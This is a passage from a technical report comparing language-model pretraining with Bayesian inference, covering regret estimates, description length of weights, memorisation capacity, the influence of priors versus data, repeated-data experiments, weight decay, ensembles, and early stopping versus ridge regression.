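The estimated regret is between a third and a sixth of the textbook figure. This doesn't show that SGD learns more efficiently than a Bayesian, because the textbook formula doesn't give the Bayesian's regret at 20 tokens per parameter. Like the free-energy formula, it describes the limit of large n for a fixed model, and the terms it leaves out can be very large when d is 70 billion.

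Linear regression shows how much they can matter. Suppose each observation is a weighted sum of d independent inputs plus noise, the inputs and the noise all have a variance of 1, and the prior gives each weight a variance of 1/d. The exact Bayesian's expected regret is then close to

(d/2) × ln(1 + n/d)

When n is much larger than d, this is about (d/2) × ln n minus (d/2) × ln d. The textbook formula keeps only the first term. With Chinchilla's d and n, the full expression gives 0.08 nats per observation, which is a ninth of the textbook figure and less than either estimate for Chinchilla. This shows that a Bayesian's excess loss could be far below 0.70 nats per observation even in a regular model, though it doesn't show that a Bayesian would beat SGD on text, because language modelling isn't linear regression. Neural networks are also singular, which lowers the coefficient of ln n below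 d/2.

Which regret is larger also depends on the amount of data. The textbook regret grows with the logarithm of n, while the fitted regret grows as a power of D, with an exponent of 0.63 or 0.72. If the fits held for longer runs, a 70-billion-parameter model's regret would overtake the textbook figure at about 9 trillion tokens with the original constants and about 27 trillion with the refit. That crossover would not be evidence that SGD had become worse than Bayesian inference.

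The estimates for Chinchilla are rough in other ways. Each loss behind the fit comes from the end of a separate run, when the learning rate has usually fallen. Partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss on the next batch is typically worse than the final loss of a shorter run that ends there. The true regret is therefore probably higher than the table suggests. The experiments also used only 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and about half of each total comes from the part of Chinchilla's run beyond that range. The constants are uncertain too, since the standard error of B in the refit is more than half its value. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reconstructs the data again and supports Besiroglu and colleagues' conclusion that the original confidence intervals were far too narrow.

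### How much information the weights hold

The prequential code transmits both the data and the trained network, so part of its length must describe the network. Blier and Ollivier suggest estimating this part by subtracting the final network's loss on the same data, which leaves the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The same estimate appears in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026).

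Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied the estimate to single-pass pretraining. The scaling law predicts that the area grows more slowly than the data, as D^(1 − β), or D^0.63 with the refit. On the Pythia models, they measured an exponent of 0.5 ± 0.1. The information per parameter therefore falls as models get larger, if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. At the sizes they tested, the estimate was longer than a code that stores each weight in 4 bits, but they expect it to become shorter at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. Applying the same subtraction to the scaling-law estimates for Chinchilla gives 0.04 to 0.06 nats per token, or 1.3 to 1.6 bits per parameter.

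Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that the subtraction doesn't produce a message anyone could decode. They also show why the prequential code is a wasteful description of the network. Its expected length is the entropy of the text plus the sum of the KL divergences between the true source and the network at each step. The entropy is the unpredictable part of the text, so even a perfect predictor would have to encode it, but the network learns nothing from it.

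In their alternative, a student network generates candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher network trained on real text picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The message contains only the chosen candidate's number, not any particular training text, and the student then trains on the chosen batch. The message length is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when their predictions are similar, however unpredictable the text.

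For networks with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, this code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. At 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as the models grew. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. But the code describes the student, not the network trained on real text. It also includes bits for information that the student learned early and later forgot, so it may still overstate how much information the final weights hold.

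*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the older approach some justification by proving that prequential regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. But the proof measures that length against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces given the inputs, not the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. The result therefore doesn't show that training follows a posterior with the distribution of starting weights as its prior.

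Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate gives a description length that does use the starting distribution. The length for a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its probability under that distribution. For their 31-million-parameter Pythia model, this comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, which is more than storing every weight at 32-bit precision would take. The true length is probably lower, because their method underestimates volume. The comparison suggests that compression is currently easier to demonstrate by following the training process than by measuring the region where it ends.

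### Predictions outside the training text

Code length measures how well a learner predicted the data it received, so it can't determine what a model does on inputs unlike those data, and neither can the population loss. In the small example, "always 1" and "1 except on C" have the same code length.

The code length also includes losses from the whole run, even the early part when the network predicted poorly. In one of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code became shorter than the uniform code only after 5,000. Two networks could therefore end with the same loss and have very different code lengths. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) similarly notes that a model that takes more steps to converge can still have a higher marginal likelihood if it predicted the early data better.

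A model's code length on text can be a poor guide to how well it compresses other inputs. Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and used them to compress a larger sample of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. A network with 3.2 million parameters compressed the text to 17% of its original size, compared with 31% for one with 200,000 parameters. But the larger network expanded the images to 216% of their original size and the speech to 228%, while the smaller one expanded them to 194% and 147%. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed the same images to less than half their size, better than PNG did.

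Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their guarantees cover next-token prediction in contexts from the training source, but not the quality of the text a model generates.

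## How much the data leave for a prior to decide

The four views disagree first about how much influence a prior can have after training on so much text. If pretraining samples from a posterior, a function's volume in weight space helps determine whether training finds it. If fresh data make Bayesian methods unnecessary, as Aitchison argues, volume should matter only where the data are sparse. In the formula for the posterior, the influences of the prior and the data are both expressed in nats, so they can be compared directly.

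### Prior and data in the same unit

Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) for their 31-million-parameter Pythia model, which is a negative log probability of about 830 million nats. The model is smaller than any that Biderman and colleagues describe, but if it was trained on the same 300 billion tokens as theirs, this comes to about 0.0028 nats per training token.

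In a true posterior, this figure limits the prior's influence. No function can have a prior probability above 1, so another function's log prior can exceed the trained network's by at most 830 million nats. If that function's loss is more than 0.0028 nats per token higher, the data outweigh the prior's preference for it, however simple it is. Giving every correct token a probability 0.3% lower than the trained network does would raise the loss by more than that.

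The estimate uses a cutoff of 0.01 nats per token, which is looser than this margin. Weights drawn from the posterior of a regular model have a total excess loss of about half a nat per parameter, which here is 15.5 million nats, or 0.00005 per token. Scherlis and Belrose found that this model's volume shrinks with the cutoff about as fast as a regular model's does, so tightening the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.00005 would add about 82 million nats. That would raise the ceiling only from 0.0028 to 0.0030.

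The error in the other direction is probably larger. The method tends to underestimate volume, so the true figure may be well below 830 million nats. It also misses the copies of the network that differ only in the order of their hidden units, but a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings, and counting them would lower the figure by only about 5,900 nats.

The result is harder to extend to larger models, because they train on many fewer tokens per parameter. The same penalty per parameter would be far larger per token.

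### How much a parameter can store

Experiments on memorisation give a much lower figure for what weights can take in from data than Scherlis and Belrose's 39 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens. Each sequence contained 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits. One random sequence doesn't help predict another, so a network can encode its training sequences in fewer bits only by storing them. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits each network saved this way and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

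The plateau was at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Networks trained at 16-bit precision averaged 3.5 bits and those trained at 32-bit precision 3.8, so doubling the bits used to store each weight added very little capacity. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may fail to find weights that store more.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for storing invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of transformers, and found about 0.8 bits. Capacity seems to depend on the architecture and on what the network has to store.

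Filling this capacity also takes many passes over the data. Morris and colleagues trained each network for a million steps with batches of 2,048, which amounts to about 256 passes over a dataset of 8 million sequences. After those passes, one network had stored little more than half as much from that dataset as from smaller ones.

The table divides three possible numbers of bits per parameter by the number of training tokens per parameter. The 39-bit column uses the volume estimate, the 3.6-bit column the memorisation capacity, and the 1-bit column the code length that Qiu and colleagues measured for networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each entry is the difference in loss, in nats per token, above which the prior could not change the outcome.

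| Model | Tokens per parameter | At 39 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits | At 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 31M | 9,700 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,200 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 170 | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Trinity Large | 43 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Only the 39-bit figure uses the distribution of starting weights as its prior, and it is probably too high. The lower figures describe how much information the weights hold or could hold about the data. Random networks are a poor guide to trained ones, so the true value under that prior is probably higher than the lower figures.

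For Olmo 3 32B, that leaves a range from 0.004 to 0.16 nats per token. The top of the range is slightly above the larger of the two estimates, 0.075 and 0.14, of what Chinchilla lost through limited data at the end of its run. The tiny figure for Pythia 31M therefore doesn't show that a prior is negligible in every large model.

However, the ceiling assumes an alternative with a prior probability close to 1, such as a network that has learned nothing. A realistic alternative has also learned English grammar and many facts, and its prior probability is nearly as low as the trained network's. The prior can then favour one over the other only by the difference between their log prior probabilities, which are large in magnitude and similar.

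### Under- and overparameterised models

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, use a small example to show how the balance of parameters and data changes the role of a prior. They fit a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each degree, to noisy points. A setting called k scales the high-degree polynomials up or down relative to the low-degree ones, and a larger k gives a stronger preference for low-degree curves.

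With fewer polynomials than data points, only one set of weights minimises the squared error. Making a polynomial ten times larger divides its weight by ten and leaves the fitted curve unchanged, so k has no effect. With more polynomials than points, infinitely many curves pass through all of the points. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, and the scaling determines which curve that is.

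For each k, Lavie and colleagues added up the test error over three target functions and recorded the lowest total that any number of polynomials achieved. In the underparameterised regime, with fewer polynomials than data points, this lowest error was the same for every k. In the overparameterised regime it varied with k, although a wide range of settings worked about equally well. The number of polynomials mattered much more than k, and the underparameterised fits were good only when that number was chosen carefully. Choosing it is a kind of prior, since it gives every curve of higher degree a probability of zero.

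Large language models are underparameterised by the counting measure. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 family, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Lavie and colleagues nevertheless recommend the overparameterised regime for language models, because developers train a large model only once and can't train many versions to find the right size. Current single-pass runs don't follow this recommendation.

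Experiments on text also place such models in the underparameterised regime, at least for typical passages. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on carefully deduplicated web text. Loss on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the network's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. With a large enough training set, the networks completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Their fitted formula predicts that at 100 or more tokens per parameter, nobody could tell from the loss whether an average passage had been in the training data.

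Counting tokens and parameters can hide parts of a model that the data barely constrain. Linear regression with a Bayesian prior shows how. If the noise has variance σ² and the prior gives each weight a variance τ² around zero, the estimate in each direction is a weighted average of the prior's value, zero, and the value that fits the data best. The prior's share is

(σ² / τ²) / (s + σ² / τ²)

Here s is the sum of the squared inputs along that direction over all the data. When σ² equals τ², the prior's share is about one millionth if s is a million and one half if s is 1. When s is zero, the prior alone determines the weight. A model can have a thousand tokens for every parameter and still have many directions along which few tokens have any input.

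### Rare and absent inputs

The same reasoning applies to behaviours. Suppose a behaviour affects a fraction q of n training tokens, and getting it right lowers the loss by δ nats each time. Over the whole run, the evidence in its favour is

n × q × δ

A network that gets the behaviour right will have a lower posterior probability than one that doesn't if its log prior probability is lower by more than the evidence in its favour. The table uses the Llama model's 15 trillion training tokens and a δ of 1, so the better network gives the correct token a probability 2.7 times as high. The last column converts the evidence into a number of parameters, at 3.6 bits each.

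| Share of training tokens (q) | Tokens affected | Evidence (nats) | Parameters it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 15 million | 15 million | 6 million |
| 10^−9 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| 10^−12 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 10^−12, the evidence makes the better network about 3 million times as probable as it would otherwise be, but this is only 15 nats, or 22 bits. If the behaviour needs more than about six parameters of its own, a true posterior favours the network without it. With a smaller loss difference, the behaviour has to appear more often to provide the same evidence. If δ is 0.1, it has to appear in 150 places.

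Rare behaviours often depend on the same mechanism, so the data can provide strong evidence for that mechanism even when they provide little for each behaviour. If a million facts each affect 15 tokens, a mechanism that improved the prediction of every one of those tokens by one nat would raise the log-likelihood by 15 million nats, though each fact would contribute only 15. The prior therefore has most influence over isolated quirks and one-off facts, and much less over general skills that are useful on rare inputs.

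If developers include a document seven times, as the Olmo team did with some of their best web pages, it contributes to the likelihood seven times, although the copies carry no more information than one. Rare material from favoured sources therefore needs fewer distinct appearances to outweigh the prior in the posterior given that training mix.

Biderman and colleagues found that, about 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose key terms appeared often in the training data. Smaller models mostly showed no such link. The Bayesian picture predicts that frequency matters, but so does any account in which a network must see a fact many times to learn it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the prior outweighs rare evidence or the optimiser has not yet fully learned from it.

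Training provides no evidence about inputs that never appear, like C in the example at the start of the report, however long it lasts. If two regions' losses differ only on such inputs, the free-energy crossover between them never happens, because n times a training-loss difference of zero is still zero. The simpler region's advantage grows with the logarithm of n.

A prior that favours simple functions also favours treating unfamiliar text like similar familiar text, so behaviour on inputs absent from the training data isn't arbitrary. The posterior view could make a practical difference on these inputs, but the training loss can't show whether training produced the network that the prior would have favoured.

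### Repeated data as a test

Aitchison expects Bayesian methods to help when training makes many passes over the data, so reusing text tests his argument. Two common techniques come close to Bayesian methods. Strong weight decay acts like a prior, and ensembles average the predictions of several models. If fresh data are what make Bayesian averaging unnecessary, both techniques should help when training repeats the data.

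Muennighoff and colleagues laid the ground for this work in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Contrary to earlier recommendations, they found that training language models for several epochs helps, with diminishing returns. They extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues by replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number:

U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−(E − 1) / R*))

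U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of epochs, and the fitted constant R* sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which uses the same formula, points out that the effective number of tokens never exceeds (1 + R*) × U, however many times a model sees the data. The formula also never predicts that repetition will harm the model, because each extra epoch adds to the effective number of tokens.

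In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) later tested how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Under the standard recipe, too many epochs or parameters did raise the loss on new text. Even with the best number of epochs, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. Kim and colleagues note that when Muennighoff's team fitted their formula, they left out most of the runs that overfitted.

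The larger of these models were overparameterised even when capacity and data are both measured in bits. At a loss of about 3.6 nats per token, 200 million tokens contain roughly a billion bits. By the estimate of Morris and colleagues, a network with 300 million parameters could just about store that much, and one with 1.4 billion could store almost five times as much.

### Stronger regularisation

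Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. Developers tend to copy the usual weight decay of 0.1 from earlier recipes.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Best number of epochs with weight decay at 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs with that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
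| 300 million | 0.7 | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 0.3 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay was 8 to 32 times the usual value and was highest in the largest models. At that setting, every model could train for twice as many epochs before overfitting, and loss fell steadily as models grew. At a fixed model size, the best weight decay fell as the amount of data increased, while the best number of epochs rose. When model and data grew in proportion, the best weight decay and number of epochs stayed about the same.

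This is roughly how a prior should behave. Repeating a dataset sixteen times and treating every pass as new evidence amounts to raising the likelihood to the sixteenth power. Strengthening the preference for small weights restores some of the balance between prior and likelihood. The comparison is loose, because weight decay acts on the weights throughout training and does not sample from anything. It also favours weights near zero, whereas the prior in the volume hypothesis is the distribution the starting weights are drawn from.

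The result counts against the strongest form of that hypothesis in this setting. If the architecture and starting weights alone favoured good solutions enough, larger models should not have got worse under the standard recipe. The researchers had to add and tune the prior that helped.

### Ensembles

For the ensembles, Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They fitted curves to the loss and extrapolated to infinitely large models and infinitely many members. The last column gives the number of tokens the standard recipe would need to match each result.

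| Recipe, trained on 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss (nats per token) | Tokens the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 460 million |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, same settings as for one model | 3.34 | |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 | |
| Unlimited model size and number of models | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

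The models that were actually trained showed most of the gain. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models together matched what the standard recipe would have achieved with 3.75 times as much data, and a single one matched what it would have achieved with 2.09 times as much. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for one infinitely large model.

Aitchison's argument predicts these gains for repeated data. The gains also fit the posterior view in one respect, because averaging partly cancelled the errors of overfitted members, much as it does with draws from a posterior. The members that worked best in a large ensemble were trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model of the same size, with half the weight decay, and each was more overfitted on its own.

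The ensembles still weren't Bayesian model averages. Nothing shows that their members were distributed according to posterior probabilities, and Kim and colleagues averaged logits, a network's scores before conversion to probabilities. If two models assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct one of two possible tokens, averaging their logits gives 0.25, whereas an equally weighted Bayesian average gives 0.30.

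The size of the gain also doesn't show how much of it comes from reusing data, since an ensemble of models trained once on fresh text would beat its typical member too. The paper mainly compares recipes that all reuse the data. A sharper test would train the same ensembles on the same number of fresh tokens and check whether the gain shrank. If Aitchison's argument is right, it would shrink, and whatever remained would do little for calibration.

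Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the better recipes kept their advantage even though nearly every model then had more tokens than parameters. The best loss for each recipe fell toward a similar limit as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. If that pattern held, a thousandfold increase in data would shrink the gap between recipes only to about a fifth of its size. In a regular model, by contrast, a fixed prior's effect on the loss fades at least as fast as one over the amount of data. The trend covers only an eightfold range of data, so it is weak evidence about trillions of tokens.

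Weight decay did not help, however, when Kim and colleagues trained a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging eight such models raised the mean score on three mathematics tests from 35.8% to 40.6%, above the 39.2% from training one model on all 73 billion tokens of the collection. The pretrained weights may already have acted as a good prior, in which case weight decay would only have discarded it by pulling them towards zero.

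### The value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured more directly when reuse becomes harmful. They trained transformers with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, for 1 to 16 epochs and for 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. For every repeated run, they found how many fresh tokens a single-pass model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. The value of a repeated token is then

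(equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

The value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one is 1 if the two are equally useful and 0 if the repeated token is worthless. During a second epoch, it was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every budget. By eight epochs, the average value had fallen to about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter and to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter. A negative value means that the model would have been better if training had stopped after one epoch. The effective-data formula can't represent negative values, which occurred in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check. Nearly all of those runs had many extra epochs for their amount of unique text per parameter.

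Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten at 300. This number of epochs barely depended on model size. But when Chai and Xiong fixed the unique data at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, because the larger model had less text per parameter.

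Chai and Xiong also compared each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, followed a simple law:

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

Training for 16 epochs adds 0.066 bits per byte with 5 unique tokens per parameter and 0.015 with 20. All the runs used the same training recipe, so the law describes data reuse without the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues found necessary.

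The loss also depended on the order of the repeats. Repeating each portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out, although each token occurred the same number of times in both runs. A posterior depends only on how often each token occurs, so it can't explain this difference.

These results suggest a change to Aitchison's account. A second pass over the data completely breaks his independence condition, yet it is nearly as useful as fresh data. Unique text per parameter predicts the damage from repetition better than whether training reuses any text. If the law held at the size of Olmo 3 32B, a second pass over its 5.5 trillion tokens would add less than 0.0001 bits per byte to the average loss. That model has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest in the grid, so the figure is a long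 extrapolation. The tokens that appear fifteen times in a training run also contribute almost nothing to the average.

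## What stopping before convergence does to the comparison

A pretraining run ends when the tokens or the budget run out, usually while the loss is still falling, so it stops short of the kind of steady state Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe. How much the resulting weights differ from a posterior depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space, and the difference can be calculated exactly for a bowl-shaped loss.

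### One direction of a quadratic loss

Near a minimum, the average loss along one direction is (h/2)(w − w*)², where h is the curvature and w* is the value that fits the data best. Suppose the starting value w₀ comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, closes the gap to w* exponentially:

w(t) = m × w* + (1 − m) × w₀, where m = 1 − exp(−ht)

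Here t is the training time (the learning rate times the number of steps) and m is the fraction learned. A fraction 1 − m of each run's starting value remains, so the variance across random starts is τ²(1 − m)².

A Bayesian who uses the same bell curve as a prior and sees n observations with unit noise also ends up with a bell curve, with its centre moved a fraction nhτ² / (1 + nhτ²) of the way to w*. If we call that fraction m as well, the posterior variance is τ²(1 − m), without the square. The table sets τ to 1 and both t and n to 10.

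| Curvature h | Learned by gradient flow | Learned by the posterior | Variance across random starts | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 0.000000002 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 0.135 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the steep direction, gradient flow greatly understates the uncertainty. Every run ends at almost exactly the same value, while the posterior after ten noisy observations has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the gentle direction, gradient flow and Bayesian updating learn about the same amount, with training time corresponding to the number of observations. But gradient flow loses 18% of its starting variance there, and the posterior loses only 9%.

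A tempered posterior can't repair the mismatch, because raising the likelihood to a power multiplies n by the same number in every direction. Matching what gradient flow has learned would require a power of about 2,200 in directions with curvature 1 and 1.05 in directions with curvature 0.01. Tempering would also leave the variances wrong.

A run that doesn't resemble a posterior sample can still predict well. If the true weight is drawn from the prior, then at a curvature of 1 the expected squared error of the weight is 0.10 for gradient flow from a random start and 0.18 for a posterior draw. At a curvature of 0.01, the errors are 1.73 and 1.82. Gradient flow has the lower error in both cases because it keeps less randomness than a posterior draw.

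### When the two distributions coincide

The variances τ²(1 − m)² and τ²(1 − m) are equal when m is 0 or 1. Training to convergence without noise leaves only those two values. In an overparameterised linear model, the data fix some directions completely and leave the others at their starting values. The noiseless posterior likewise has no variance in the fixed directions and the full prior variance elsewhere. Drawing random weights and training them to convergence therefore gives an exact posterior sample. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this method, sample-then-optimize, at the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* in 2017. Lyle and colleagues relied on it when they estimated marginal likelihoods from training losses.

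This helps explain why the posterior picture fits the networks of Mingard and colleagues, which were overparameterised and trained to zero error on clean labels. In pretraining, the network is not overparameterised, its error does not reach zero, and its labels are not clean.

The match also requires each weight's starting variance to be proportional to its learning speed. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, and noiseless data fix that sum at 1. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount. If both start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the first weight ends with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, exactly as in the posterior. If the second weight's starting variance is only 0.25, the posterior changes the first weight more, because the first weight's prior is wider, and gives it a mean of 0.8. Gradient descent still gives it a mean of 0.5.

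He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, examined infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Two kernels, functions that measure how strongly the outputs for two inputs are linked, describe such a network. One gives the distribution of functions that random weights produce. The other, the neural tangent kernel, determines how training on one input changes the output for another. It equals the first kernel plus a contribution from the weights before the final layer. Because the two kernels differ, a fully trained wide network is not a posterior sample, even after it has converged on noiseless data.

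Training only the final layer restores the match with the posterior, but it leaves the earlier layers random. Bobby He and colleagues instead added a fixed random function to each network's output to supply the missing starting variance. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then an exact posterior sample, though under a prior given by the tangent kernel. Ensembles of these networks made more cautious predictions than ordinary ensembles and sometimes did better on unfamiliar inputs. For ordinary training, the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found can at best be approximate.

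Another change is needed when the data are noisy. A method by Osband and others, which He and colleagues describe, adds fresh random noise to every training target and pulls the weights towards a random draw from the prior. In the one-direction example, the random start contributes a variance of τ²(1 − m)² and the added noise contributes τ²m(1 − m). Together they give τ²(1 − m), the posterior variance. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) develops sampling methods of this general kind for much larger linear models. Pretraining has no equivalent step. Text is unpredictable, but two runs on the same text see the same tokens, so the unpredictability doesn't make the runs differ the way independent noise would.

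### Noise in a single pass

Small batches do add randomness, because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. In linear regression with unit noise, the gradient error from a single example has a variance of roughly h along a direction with curvature h. Once the weight is close to w*, these errors keep pushing it away and the curvature keeps pulling it back. For a constant, small learning rate, the two effects balance when the weight's variance is about t / (2n), where n is now the number of examples in the pass. If t and n are fixed, this variance doesn't depend on batch size.

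The posterior variance in a steep direction is about 1 / (nh). Noise from a single pass leaves ht/2 times that variance, so the two match at only one curvature. With 1,000 examples and a training time of 10, single-pass noise gives a variance of about 0.005 at a curvature of 1, compared with 0.001 for the posterior. Without noise, the variance was practically zero, so single-pass noise replaces a variance that is far too small with one that is too large.

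Noise barely affects the gentle direction, where the curvature is 0.01. It adds about 0.0009 to the variance of 0.82 left over from the random start. The run has learned 9.5% of that direction, while the posterior with 1,000 examples would have learned 91% and have a variance of 0.09.

The same balance explains Scherlis and Belrose's point that equal noise in every direction could produce the posterior, while SGD's noise can't. With equal noise, the variance settles at a value proportional to 1/h, as in the posterior, whereas with noise proportional to h, like SGD's, it settles at the same value in every direction. Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run reduces the jitter in steep directions but can't help the gentle ones, which by then have even less time to learn.

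### Early stopping as a form of regularisation

Stopping training early helps prevent overfitting. Applied mathematicians were using this method by the 1970s, and neural network researchers by the late 1980s. It is closely related to ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. If the noise and the prior on the weights are both Gaussian, the ridge solution at the right penalty is the Bayesian posterior mean.

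Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge regression with gradient flow started from zero. Along a direction with curvature s, ridge regression with penalty λ learns a fraction s / (s + λ), and gradient flow run for time t learns 1 − exp(−ts). No choice of λ makes these fractions equal in every direction. With λ = 1/t, however, they differ by at most about 20 percentage points, and gradient flow's fraction is at most 1.30 times ridge regression's.

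This last number leads to the main result. An estimate can go wrong by missing some of the signal or by fitting some of the noise. Gradient flow always misses less of the signal than ridge regression does. Its error from noise is at most 1.30² times as large, so its total expected error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any stopping time and any set of inputs. If the true weights come from a prior that treats all directions alike, and each method uses its best setting, the ratio of their errors is between 1 and 1.22. So when the noise and weights are normally distributed, a run stopped at the right time before convergence has an average error at most 22% higher than that of the exact Bayesian estimate.

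Gradient flow also minimises a penalised loss exactly, but the penalty depends on the direction. For curvature s and training time t, it is s / (exp(ts) − 1). At t = 10, the penalty is 0.095 for a curvature of 0.01, close to the ridge penalty of 0.1, but 0.00005 for a curvature of 1. Stopping training early is therefore like using a Bayesian prior that barely constrains high-curvature directions.

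Ali and colleagues' results cover the average prediction when the weights start at zero. A random start leaves extra variance in the weights of a single run, though averaging over an ensemble of runs could remove it.

### Gradient descent, ridge regression and a single pass

Ali and colleagues studied training on the whole dataset at every step, while pretraining uses each batch about once. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the excess risk of ridge regression, full-batch gradient descent stopped early, and online SGD, all on the same n examples. Online SGD uses each example for one update and lowers its learning rate as it goes. Excess risk is how much the expected error on new data exceeds the best possible.

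They found that gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, and that on some problems it is better by a factor that grows as a power of n, even when ridge regression uses its best penalty. The table from the one-direction example suggests why. At a curvature of 1, gradient flow leaves 0.005% of the signal unlearned, while the posterior leaves 9.1%. When most of the signal lies in steep directions, the part the posterior leaves unlearned makes up most of ridge regression's error.

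Ridge regression is the best method on average only if the true weights look like draws from its prior. The problems on which it does much worse have true weights that are unlikely under that prior, so its poor results there don't show that Bayesian inference is worse in general.

Neither early-stopped gradient descent nor online SGD is always better. Wu and colleagues constructed problems on which gradient descent does much worse than SGD even with the best stopping time. But if the curvatures fall quickly and smoothly from one direction to the next, gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor and can be much better. This includes every problem in which the curvature of the i-th steepest direction is proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1. The table below gives earlier results that Wu and colleagues collected for this class. In the table, r is higher when more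 of the signal lies in steep directions, and a method is optimal if no other method's worst-case error falls faster as n grows.

| Method | Use of the data | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Solves a penalised fit to all examples | r is between 0 and 1 |
| Online SGD | One update per example | r is at least (a − 1)/(2a) |
| Gradient descent, stopped early | All examples at every step | r is 0 or more |

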